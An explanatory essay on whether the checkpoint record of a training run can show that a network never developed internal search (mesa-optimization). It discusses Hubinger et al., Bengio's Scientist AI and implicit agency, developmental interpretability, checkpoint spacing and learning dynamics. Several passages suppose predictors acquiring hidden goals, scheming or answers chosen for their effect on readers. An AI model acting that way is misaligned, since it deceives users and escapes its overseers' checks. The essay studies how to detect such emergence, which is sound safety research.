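# Training-trajectory evidence for the emergence of internal search in neural networks

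## The claim to be tested and the training record

Training-trajectory evidence is evidence about what a neural network has learned that comes from the history of its training rather than from the finished network alone. Researchers use it to determine when a skill or an internal mechanism appeared, and sometimes to argue that a mechanism never appeared. Showing that a mechanism never appeared is harder, and it matters most for a mechanism called internal search.

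A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. At the start of training the weights are random and the outputs are useless. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For a network that has to predict, the usual loss is the average negative log probability that the network gave to the right answers:

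$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for a question and $y_i$ for its answer. A confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss and a confident wrong one adds a lot. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the procedure draws a small random batch $B$ of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

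$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Nobody writes the algorithm that the network ends up running. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The training trajectory is the full path the weights take, but developers save only some points along it, so researchers have to infer what happened between checkpoints. A checkpoint still contains much more information than a log of the loss, because it is a complete working network that researchers can later test in ways nobody had thought of during the run.

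### What internal search is

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the standard treatment of the idea that training might produce a network that searches, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. SGD is an optimizer because it searches through weights. A network that SGD produces may also be one, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"). The term applies to the whole network because of the algorithm it runs, and doesn't imply a separate agent inside it.

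Internal search, put in terms that a researcher could look for, is computation inside a network that forms several candidates, evaluates them and lets the result decide the output. All of these parts have to be there. A network that represents five possible moves and then plays the one that habit dictates does not search. (Researchers who looked for planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban used a three-part test of their own.)

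The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so behaviour is only indirect evidence of whether the system meets it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well because a person searched for a good design, but which runs no algorithm itself. In their maze example, one network could store every turn of the route and another could run a general path-finding procedure. Both would produce the same outputs on that maze, but only the second network searches.

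Why would SGD ever produce the second kind? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose that training has a budget $P$ of "optimization power", measured in bits, where one bit cuts the set of remaining policies in half. The situations that the network will meet come in $N$ kinds, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ of the budget on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching every time it runs. It spends the rest on ready-made responses, and has to share that remainder among all $N$ kinds. Each situation then receives

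$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. If $f$ rises ever more steeply, the best $x$ within the budget is the one where $f'(x) = N$: it pays to keep building search ability until one more bit of it would cost $N$ bits of training. So the more varied the situations, the more search pays. The model rests on what its authors admit are questionable simplifications, and it leaves open whether SGD can actually find the thing that would pay. They also list a pressure in the opposite direction. If the network has little computation to spend on each answer, ready-made responses look better than search.

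### Search without a goal

A system can search without having any preference about what happens in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They argue that a classifier trained with the log loss above has no such preference, but that a classifier that artificially gives one class double weight does.

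Bengio and colleagues also treat planning and reasoning as optimization problems of the same general sort: somewhere in a vast space there is a good strategy, or a good explanation, and the system has to find it. Consider a network that must say how likely it is that rain fell, given that the grass is wet. It might form several candidate explanations $h$ (rain, melted snow, a sprinkler) and score each by

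$$\log p(h) + \log p(\text{wet grass} \mid h)$$

that is, by how plausible the explanation was beforehand and how well it accounts for the evidence. If the scores then settle the answer, this is internal search in the full sense. Yet nothing in the score depends on what anyone will do after reading the answer. Now swap in a score that ranks possible answers by their effect on the reader. The apparatus that forms and compares candidates could stay much as it was, but the network now contains goal-directed machinery: internal search, or an equivalent mechanism, whose evaluation favours outcomes in the world over accurate answers.

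Finding search in a predictor therefore does not prove that it has a goal. One has to examine the evaluation, which may be a small part of the whole. The phrase "or an equivalent mechanism" raises the opposite problem, that a network may be goal-directed without searching. A chess network that proposes a move instantly, without comparing lines of play, still acts on what Bengio and colleagues call implicit planning, learned during training. Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search is enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but do not know whether it is necessary or sufficient. Proving that no search formed would therefore not fully prove that no goal-directed machinery formed.

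### Why the question arises for networks that only infer

Internal search is also a concern in systems that do not act. Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, Scientist AI, which is meant to be safe because it does not act and is designed to have no hidden goals. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the observed data, and an inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer. Every consistent question has exactly one correct probability, which is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's prior plausibility and fit to the data. A system that returned exactly this number could not choose an answer for its effects. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the principle in *The Scientist AI* as disentangling understanding from preference over how the world unfolds.

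Nobody can compute the average because the number of alternative explanations grows exponentially. A neural network has to approximate it instead, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network will not be a perfect optimum. The guarantee covers the ideal system, but developers would deploy a network that only approximates that system, in a way that depends on training.

They discuss several ways agency might emerge. A system that maximized the long-run accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling, and when any of several predictions would come true if made, even an honest predictor is in effect choosing among futures. They propose design rules to counter these risks: a fixed training objective with no feedback from the real world, no memory that persists between questions, and questions posed as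 if the answer could not influence anything.

Bengio and colleagues also give two reasons why a hidden agenda should be rare. First, a theory that contains one needs extra bits to describe, and ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Second, if an inference network with limited computing power used some of it for scheming, its predictions elsewhere would get worse. The first reason applies to the theories that the world model generates, and provides no comparable figure for the inference network's weights. The second applies to the network, but only to computation that doesn't improve its predictions, and search over explanations might improve them a good deal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that emergent agency needs more research.

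The argument has since become more formal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Yoshua Bengio, addresses "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, a property that *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, calls consequence invariance. Bengio's team proves that, under assumptions about the training dynamics and about how sparse dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to yield a predictor whose guarded use does harm above a set threshold. To do such harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many questions. Such patterns are rare among randomly initialized networks, and training does not directly push towards them.

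A training record could help test those assumptions. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme, Bengio argues that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small share of the space of predictors. But SGD follows the slope of the loss rather than drawing networks from that space at random. It would push a network towards search over explanations whenever that search improved predictions, but may well not push it towards an evaluation that favours outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system able to reason about optimizers, as it must to predict human beings, can probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. A predictor could in that way acquire most of the parts of a goal-directed system just by getting better at prediction.

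In principle, the final weights settle whether the finished network searches, because they determine every step of its computation, but in practice inspecting them may not answer the question. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, since networks were difficult to interpret and nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer". Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models do and what researchers understand of how they do it. Testing behaviour does not close this gap. An agent that has only seen red doors may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and it behaves the same in every training maze either way.

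A series of checkpoints lets researchers ask the narrower question of what changed between one checkpoint and the next. The change may involve a small part of the network, and its timing may be a clue to its function. The series can also show that a mechanism formed and later disappeared, which the final weights cannot show.

### The argument in three premises

Someone who wants to use the training record to show that a network did not acquire internal search will need an argument of roughly this form:

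1. If internal search formed during training, it formed through a transition, a change in the network's structure that was fast compared with the whole of training.
2. The saved checkpoints, and the instruments that researchers applied to them, would have shown that transition.
3. Researchers have correctly explained every transition they saw as something other than the formation of search.

Therefore, no internal search formed.

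The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premises need quite different support.

Premise 1 is a general claim about how networks learn. Theories of learning dynamics bear on it, but the training histories of networks that demonstrably learned to search bear on it more directly. Hubinger and colleagues give one argument for it. SGD improves a network locally, so it can reach an algorithm only along a path on which performance more or less keeps rising. Search is complicated enough that a large part of it may have to be in place before any of it helps. If so, performance might improve suddenly once the last pieces are in place. But SGD's reliance on local improvement could also mean that it reaches search only where each piece is useful by itself, in which case search could develop gradually. The main objections to the premise are based on this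 possibility.

The relevant evidence for premise 2 is calibration, meaning how far apart the checkpoints were and whether the instruments detect search in networks where researchers know it formed. If an instrument has never detected a known case, its failure to detect search elsewhere is only weak evidence that search is absent. The loss curve is a particularly weak instrument. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on these transitions, regards training and test performance as lagging indicators of them. In his group's limited experience, a measure of the complexity of the network's current solution (now usually estimated as the local learning coefficient) changed earlier.

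Premise 3 requires mechanistic evidence showing which components changed, what they compute, and what happens to the output when a researcher removes or alters them. The word "correctly" matters because two mechanisms can form during the same stretch of training, and a good account of one leaves the other unexplained. Evidence from other networks can support premise 1, but premises 2 and 3 are about one particular run and have to be established for that run.

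### The hope behind developmental interpretability

The closest published idea to premise 1 is the working hypothesis of a research programme called developmental interpretability. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues launched it in July 2023 with *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, after a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory (SLT). SLT is the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The programme would follow a network's structure as it forms, one transition at a time, whereas mechanistic interpretability usually analyses a finished network. Developmental biologists similarly explain an animal by following the embryo.

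Hoogland and colleagues hoped to work out the computational structure of the final network by combining what they learned about the transitions over the whole of training. They gave three reasons for starting with transitions. First, transitions exist. Their examples include the formation of induction heads (components of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) and the acquisition of chess concepts by the program AlphaZero. Second, transitions are easy to find because measurable quantities change sharply. Third, they may recur in similar form across networks, which would let researchers reuse an explanation from one network in another.

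For safety, the modest aim was to identify when and where to use other tools. The ambitious aim was to detect transitions towards something dangerous, such as deception, and abort training. John Wentworth, commenting on the post, thought it undersold the case. He argued that behaviour changes slowly between transitions, so an observer has time to see where it is heading, but that transitions most need detecting because extrapolation fails there.

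The hypothesis is weaker than premise 1. Hoogland and colleagues believed that enough of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in transitions to make them a useful way of organizing the study of networks, not that all of it does. That could be true even if search did not emerge in a transition in some particular network. They also acknowledged ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, with most important structures forming gradually, which would undercut premise 1. They might be too frequent to sort through, or so large that each involved most of the model, and either would make premise 3 very hard to establish. Or researchers might understand the individual structures but be unable to combine them into an account of the whole.

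The word "transition" is a further complication. In SLT, a phase transition is a shift of the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of belief over possible weights, from one kind of solution to another as the amount of data grows. A training run has no posterior, only a single set of weights that changes step by step. Hoogland and colleagues conceded that phase transitions over training have an "unclear scientific status". They conjectured that most of the changes deep learning researchers call phase transitions are also transitions in the SLT sense, because the shape of the loss governs both kinds of transition. At the time, they had checked the details in a small toy model. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the architecture behind current language models, described its evidence for a link between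 the geometry of the loss and development as "suggestive".

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, gave advice in the same period that does not depend on the conjecture. She urged colleagues who analyse a trained model to repeat the analysis on several intermediate checkpoints and see whether their account of the model's strategy still makes sense. Hoogland said his programme differs from hers mainly in its emphasis on the phase transitions of SLT. Applied to search, her approach would mean testing each checkpoint for search directly. With a reliable test, this could find search that had developed gradually, without a phase transition.

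## Choosing which checkpoints to save and what to measure

Saphra's advice to repeat an analysis at intermediate checkpoints works only if those checkpoints exist and contain what the analysis needs. Developers settle most of this before training starts, when they decide how far apart to save checkpoints, whether to save more than the weights, how many times to repeat the run with different random seeds, and which test questions to keep out of the training data. These decisions limit how well anyone can later support premise 2, that the checkpoints and instruments would have shown a transition to search if one had occurred.

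### Spacing

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a planning structure inside a Sokoban-playing agent changed between about 10 and 19 million steps of a 2,000-million-step run. If the developers had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, one every 20 million steps, none would have captured the change in progress. The first would already contain the new structure. Comparing it with the initial weights would show only that the structure formed during the first 1% of training, along with everything else the network learned in that time.

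The usual alternative is geometric spacing, in which each save comes at a fixed multiple $r$ of the previous step count. Starting from step $t_0$, the number of checkpoints needed to reach step $T$, and the number that fall in a window from $a$ to $b$, are roughly

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(T/t_0)}{\ln r}, \qquad n \approx \frac{\ln(b/a)}{\ln r}$$

With $r = 1.1$ and a start at 1 million steps, $N$ is about 80 and $n$ is 6.7, so six or seven checkpoints land in the Sokoban window. (Starting at exactly 1 million gives six, at 10.8, 11.9, 13.1, 14.4, 15.9 and 17.4 million.)

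Geometric spacing leaves wide gaps late in the run. Around step 1,500 million, neighbouring checkpoints are 140 million steps apart, so a change that took nine million steps would almost certainly fall between two of them. Geometric spacing works well if changes get slower in proportion to the age of the run. That assumption is risky for search, which may need many other skills to be in place first. A compromise is to space checkpoints geometrically until the gap reaches 20 million steps (at about step 200 million) and evenly from then on.

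| Schedule for a 2,000-million-step run | Checkpoints | Inside the 10–19 million window | Gap near step 1,500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 million steps | 100 | 0 | 20 million |
| Ratio 1.1 from 1 million | about 80 | 6 | 140 million |
| Ratio 1.1 to 200 million, then every 20 million | about 146 | 6 | 20 million |
| Every 1.5 million steps | 1,333 | 6 | 1.5 million |

Even the compromise schedule would have no checkpoint during a late change lasting nine million steps more than half the time, though it would locate the change to within 1% of training.

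The open model suites use compromises of this kind. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 language models in *Pythia*: the initial weights, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000th step to 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens (word pieces). Up to step 2,000, each checkpoint has about twice the step count of the previous one, which is much coarser spacing than a ratio of 1.1. Barez and colleagues report that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first traced them. In Pythia that would be steps 1,200 to 2,400, and only one saved checkpoint, step 2,000, falls in that range.

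Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers larger models and a longer record. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes intermediate checkpoints from every stage of development, with the data and training logs. Its early coverage looks thinner than Pythia's. The first trained checkpoints used in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) are at about 8.4 billion tokens for both the 7-billion-parameter and the 32-billion-parameter model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) starts at step 1,000 of the smaller model, or about 4.2 billion tokens. If no earlier trained checkpoints exist, an event like the formation of induction heads would be mostly or entirely over by the first one.

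Researchers also rarely analyse every checkpoint that developers saved. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, used about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly one per 20 billion tokens. That is enough to establish the order, but not to show whether a skill took one billion tokens to form or fifteen billion. For premise 2, the spacing that matters is between the checkpoints researchers analysed.

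Uneven spacing causes a smaller problem for statistics that count checkpoints. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, saved checkpoints more often early in training than later, then defined the "early" phase as the first 30% of checkpoints. That phase covers much less than 30% of training, and a different saving schedule would have moved its boundary.

### What each checkpoint has to contain

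Continuing a network's training exactly as before requires the weights, the optimizer's state, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, so a full checkpoint holds three numbers per weight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) puts the size of a full checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter, or 1,863 GiB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. A 16-bit copy of the weights alone would take about 311 GiB. For such a model, the 146-checkpoint schedule above would take 266 TiB with full checkpoints and 44 TiB with 16-bit weights alone.

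Because full checkpoints are so large, developers often save them just for crash recovery. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of the engineering behind one reinforcement learning run, describes writing 923 GB of full state to the training machine's local drive, where it would be lost if the machine were replaced. The weights alone came to about 225 GB. Researchers who want to study full checkpoints therefore have to plan to keep them.

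Saved checkpoints allow researchers to replay part of a run. Developers who had missed the early window in the Sokoban run could restart from the initial state, repeat the first 1% of training and save every 100,000 steps. This works only if they also recorded the order of the data and the computation is repeatable. A game-playing agent generates its data by playing, so they would also need to reproduce the game's randomness. If the replay diverges from the original run, it is evidence about a different run.

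Full checkpoints also allow what Barez and colleagues call forked-run experiments, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint, change a single factor and compare the results. Biderman and colleagues did something like this when they retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of Pythia runs with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced measured gender bias. To study search, researchers could leave out the examples that seem to reward looking ahead and check whether the suspected search structure still forms.

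Pythia's models all saw the same data in the same order, and a public tool reconstructs the batch at any step. The match between checkpoints and data still needs checking. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model out of its results because the available checkpoints might not match the data order. The numerical precision of saved weights is also worth recording, because the common 16-bit format BF16 can round a weight by up to 0.4%, which may erase smaller changes between neighbouring checkpoints. A reasonable plan is to save weights frequently and the full training state at perhaps every tenth checkpoint.

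### Seeds and held-out tests

A single run can't show whether the timing of a transition is typical of the training setup or an accident. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine additional runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the initial weights and batch composition. They sorted the checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights and recorded when each run changed state. At 160 million parameters, the first change came at step 2,000 in every seed, and the last came at about step 100,000 with a spread of 1,600 steps. At 410 million, the first change came at step 18,000 on average with a spread of 22,600 steps, even after they excluded two runs with loss spikes.

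The timing can be very regular at one size and erratic at another. The Sokoban window comes from one run. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more seeds but did not trace when those structures formed.

Averaging over seeds can make abrupt changes look gradual. If a metric jumps within 1,000 steps in each of ten runs, but the jumps are spread over 40,000 steps, the average climbs for 40,000 steps. Researchers should therefore plot each seed separately before averaging.

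Small pilot runs can help in choosing a schedule, since van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of linguistic information followed very similar paths at all five model sizes. But pilots cannot safely replace measurements of the large run. Biderman and colleagues report that after step 65,000, accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data. This happened only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, so a pilot at 410 million would have shown little sign of it.

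Held-out tests are questions kept out of the training data and given to every checkpoint in the same form. Training-batch loss is a poor substitute because it also varies with the difficulty of the batch. Pythia has no official validation set, so its users have to make one and check it for overlap with the training text. A test for search would need problems where looking ahead gives better results than habit, such as puzzles where the obvious first move loses.

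Choosing benchmarks of the right difficulty is hard. Every model stayed at chance on four of the eight benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used, so those four could not be used to tell when an ability emerged. Ettinger and colleagues had the same problem when they used small models to make decisions about large ones. They pooled related tasks, found substitute measures for tasks that small models could not do, and either enlarged noisy tests or dropped them.

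### Steps that disappear in the total loss

Even when checkpoints are closely spaced, the loss can fall smoothly while a network learns individual capabilities suddenly. Barez and colleagues point to the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, as one explanation. In that model, a network learns discrete units of capability, each possibly quite abruptly. The units are useful on different fractions of the data, so the network learns them at different times, and the many separate drops in loss can add up to a smooth curve.

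A small calculation shows how completely the steps can disappear. Take eight skills, each worth 0.1 of loss, and let the network half-learn them at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, doubling up to 128,000. Each skill's share of the loss follows an S-curve,

$$\ell_k(t) = \frac{0.1}{1 + e^{\,4\log_2(t/t_k)}}$$

where $t_k$ is the step at which skill $k$ is half learned. The table follows the fourth skill, with $t_4 = 8{,}000$, and the sum of all eight.

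| Step | Loss from the fourth skill | Total loss from all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
| 4,000 | 0.098 | 0.550 |
| 5,700 | 0.088 | 0.500 |
| 8,000 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 11,300 | 0.012 | 0.400 |
| 16,000 | 0.002 | 0.350 |
| 32,000 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The network learns almost the whole skill between steps 4,000 and 16,000, but the total falls by 0.1 with every doubling of the step count before, during and after that period. Between the rows, the total deviates from this straight line by at most about 2% of one skill's contribution. If rarer skills contributed less, the line would become a curve, but it still wouldn't show a separate drop for each skill.

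The calculation shows only that a smooth total is compatible with sudden learning, since eight skills that each improved slowly could add up to a very similar curve. Barez and colleagues note that a large enough transition leaves a bump, visible as a peak in the derivative of the loss, but that most transitions are too small for this. A derivative without a peak is therefore not evidence that no transition occurred.

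The remedy is to split the loss. If group $g$ makes up a fraction $f_g$ of the tokens, then

$$L(t) = \sum_g f_g \, L_g(t)$$

and a drop in one group reaches the total only after multiplication by $f_g$. Suppose search helps on one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss there by 2. The total falls by 0.0002. If the loss on single tokens varies with a standard deviation of 3, chance alone moves the average over a Pythia-sized batch of 2.1 million tokens by about 0.002, ten times as much. Collect 1,000 of the affected tokens in a held-out set and the noise is about 0.1, against a drop of 2.

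Researchers have split the loss in several ways:

- **By token.** Barez and colleagues describe a study that followed one million held-out tokens through five runs. Individual tokens showed sudden rises and falls in loss, and these recurred at consistent points across the runs.
- **By position.** Subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th isolates what the model gains from additional context. This score changes abruptly while induction heads form, when the total loss shows only a small bump.
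- **By task.** Manna and colleagues tested a small language model on 67 categories of grammar. In 24 of them it came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences early in training and kept doing so, although its grammar was improving elsewhere.

All of these splits require choosing the groups in advance, but researchers may not know which examples search would help with. POLCA avoids the choice by clustering examples whose losses change together along the main directions of training. According to Barez and colleagues, it has identified concepts that a model learned abruptly without a matching abrupt change in the total loss. POLCA is probably the best suited to search of the splits described here, because it doesn't require knowing beforehand what search would be used for.

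### Jumps that a metric creates

A badly chosen measure can also make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the network gets each right with independent probability $p$, and the test counts an answer as correct only if all ten tokens are right, so the expected score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 90%. Someone who sees only the score will report a breakthrough near the end, even though the network was improving throughout.

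Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric explained many "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, and some claimed abilities appear or disappear depending on the metric. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some reported cases but not all, because later work found sharp transitions within single training runs in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and internal representations. Those observations are the relevant ones for a training record, and I see no way to settle the question for all skills at once.

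Researchers have to check each reported jump separately, by plotting a continuous measure of the same skill next to the thresholded one. Manna and colleagues did this for grammar by tracking both accuracy and how much more probability the model assigned to correct sentences than to incorrect ones.

Measures of a network's internals can have hidden thresholds too. The score used to identify the Sokoban window reaches its maximum as soon as two groups of connections have the right signs, however weak they are. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the connections kept strengthening long afterwards, so the window dates only the change of sign.

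A continuous measure doesn't establish what happened inside the network either. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) gradually developed induction-like behaviour, but their combined effect was a sharp change in performance. They still consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a jump in mechanism.

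### Axes, smoothing and the learning rate

The same change can look sudden or gradual depending on the plot's axis. On a linear axis, the Sokoban window takes up 0.45% of the width and looks like a vertical line. On a logarithmic axis from 1 million to 2,000 million steps, it takes up 8.4% and looks like a slope. A change that lasted the entire second half of training, more than 100 times as long, would take up only slightly more of that logarithmic axis, 9.1%. Since premise 1 is about changes that are fast compared with the whole of training, the duration should be stated as a share of all training steps, whichever axis the plot uses.

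Smoothing makes a sudden jump in a metric look gradual. An exponential moving average that keeps 99% of its old value at each point needs about 230 points to show 90% of an instantaneous jump, and it makes the jump look later than it was. Joining two checkpoints with a straight line has a similar effect, because the line shows steady change whatever happened in between. Plots should show the raw values and mark each checkpoint.

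The learning rate is harder to correct for. Most schedules raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the shift in models' representations between consecutive checkpoints roughly followed this schedule, peaking around step 2,000, when the warm-up ends, and then declining. The peak could mean that new structure was forming, or only that the updates were large. Late in training, updates are small, so a structure that would have formed quickly at the full learning rate may form slowly. Researchers who kept full checkpoints can test for both effects by forking the run shortly before the change, holding the learning rate constant in one branch, and checking whether the change happens at a different step.

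## Why networks can learn in steps: saddle-to-saddle dynamics

Careful plotting can rule out jumps that a metric or an axis created, but premise 1 also needs a reason to expect real ones. The best-understood reason is saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training slows down near a sequence of saddles and the network learns something new as it leaves each one. A saddle is a point in weight space where the loss gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. SGD moves slowly where the gradient is small, so the loss stays almost flat near a saddle until the weights have drifted far enough along a downhill direction to speed up.

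### The two-layer linear case

A linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinearity between them. A single matrix could represent the same function, but the network trains differently because the weights of different layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the two-layer case exactly in 2014, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler et al., 2026) restates the solution.

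Suppose a fixed matrix maps each input to its correct output. Its singular value decomposition splits it into modes, each linking one direction of the input to one direction of the output with strength $s$. In a network that predicts film ratings, a strong mode might separate children's films from the rest, and a weak one might separate two kinds of thriller. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the network's weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode independently of the others.

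Take one mode and let $a$ be the network's first-layer weight for it and $b$ the second-layer weight. The strength learned so far is $u = ab$, and the mode contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$ to the loss. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so if both start small, both grow slowly. At $a = b = 0$ neither moves at all. That point is a saddle, since the loss falls if $a$ and $b$ grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Now assume balanced weights, $a = b$. (The difference $a^2 - b^2$ never changes under these equations, so weights that start small stay nearly balanced as they grow.) The product rule then gives

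$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u) = 2u\,(s - u)$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at $u_0$ and passes half of its target at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s} \ln\frac{s - u_0}{u_0}$$

With $u_0 = 0.0001$, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its target at time 1.3 and a mode of strength 1 at time 4.6, both approximate, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, these are roughly steps 130 and 460. The table gives the share of its target that each mode has reached, for $u_0 = 0.0001$ and $u_0 = 0.1$.

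| Time | Strength 4, from 0.0001 | Strength 1, from 0.0001 | Strength 4, from 0.1 | Strength 1, from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025% | 0.01% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 7% | 0.1% | 99% | 45% |
| 2 | over 99% | 0.5% | over 99% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99% | 4% | over 99% | 98% |
| 4 | over 99% | 23% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | over 99% | 69% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6 | over 99% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

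With the small initialization, the total loss falls from 8.5 to 0.49 by time 2, is still 0.46 at time 3, and then falls to nearly zero by time 6. With the larger initialization, it keeps falling throughout. The mode of strength 1 passes its halfway point at time 1.1 and has no plateau, because its loss is already falling at more than half its maximum rate when training begins. Both networks learn the same function.

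The initial scale sets the delay before a mode starts to rise. This delay grows with $\ln(1/u_0)$, while the rise from 10% to 90% of the mode's target takes about $2.2/s$ units of time wherever it started. Modes of strength 1 and 0.9 that start at 0.0001 pass their halfway points at 4.6 and 5.1, but each takes more than two units of time to rise, so the loss shows only one drop. For the first to reach 90% before the second reached 10%, both would have to start below about $3 \times 10^{-19}$, which no one would use in practice. So even in this simple model, whether a network learns two modes in two visible steps depends on the initial weights and on how much the modes differ in strength.

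More layers make the wait longer. With $L$ layers, the gradient part of the equation that Corlouer and colleagues derive is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{2 - 2/L}\,(s - u)$$

With three layers, a mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.0001 passes its halfway point at a time of about 20.7, compared with 4.6 for two layers. A product of three small numbers grows more slowly at first than a product of two, which matters later for a toy model of search made of three parts.

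### A large network that behaves like a small one

When the strong mode has grown and the weak one has not, the gradient is again close to zero. The network is near a second saddle, and it computes what a network with a single hidden neuron could compute. Jacot and colleagues extended this picture to deep linear networks in 2021. According to the summary of that work in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025), training from very small weights begins near the saddle at the origin, where the output is zero for every input. The weights leave this saddle in a direction where every weight matrix has rank one, meaning that each matrix passes on a single combination of its inputs, and they approach the best fit available to a network of that rank. If the fit is perfect, training stops there. Otherwise that fit is a saddle of the full network, and the weights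 stay near it until a second rank grows.

The network behaves like a smaller one during each plateau because gradient descent in very small steps never leaves the set of balanced rank-one weights if it starts there. Real weights start slightly outside this set, and the small deviation has to grow as $u$ did before it affects the output. Similarly, in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, groups of neurons come to respond identically up to scale, so each group acts as one neuron. Later saddles add new groups or split old ones.

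On this account, the network learns simple solutions first and adds complexity only when they fail to fit the data. If internal search needed units that had not yet grown, we would therefore expect the loss to plateau and then drop, at least on examples where search helps. The account gives no reason to expect this pattern if training adapts units already in use, which is how Hubinger and colleagues suggested a predictor might come to optimize. Singular learning theory explains stages differently, using the Bayesian posterior.

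### Extensions to nonlinear and deep networks

Networks in practical use are nonlinear, and proofs about nonlinear networks cover much less of training. Bantzis and colleagues study deep networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. They prove that in the direction in which the weights can leave the origin fastest, the deeper layers have approximately rank one. In layer $\ell$, the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest is at most of order $\ell^{-1/4}$. This bound shrinks slowly with depth, halving only when $\ell$ increases sixteenfold.

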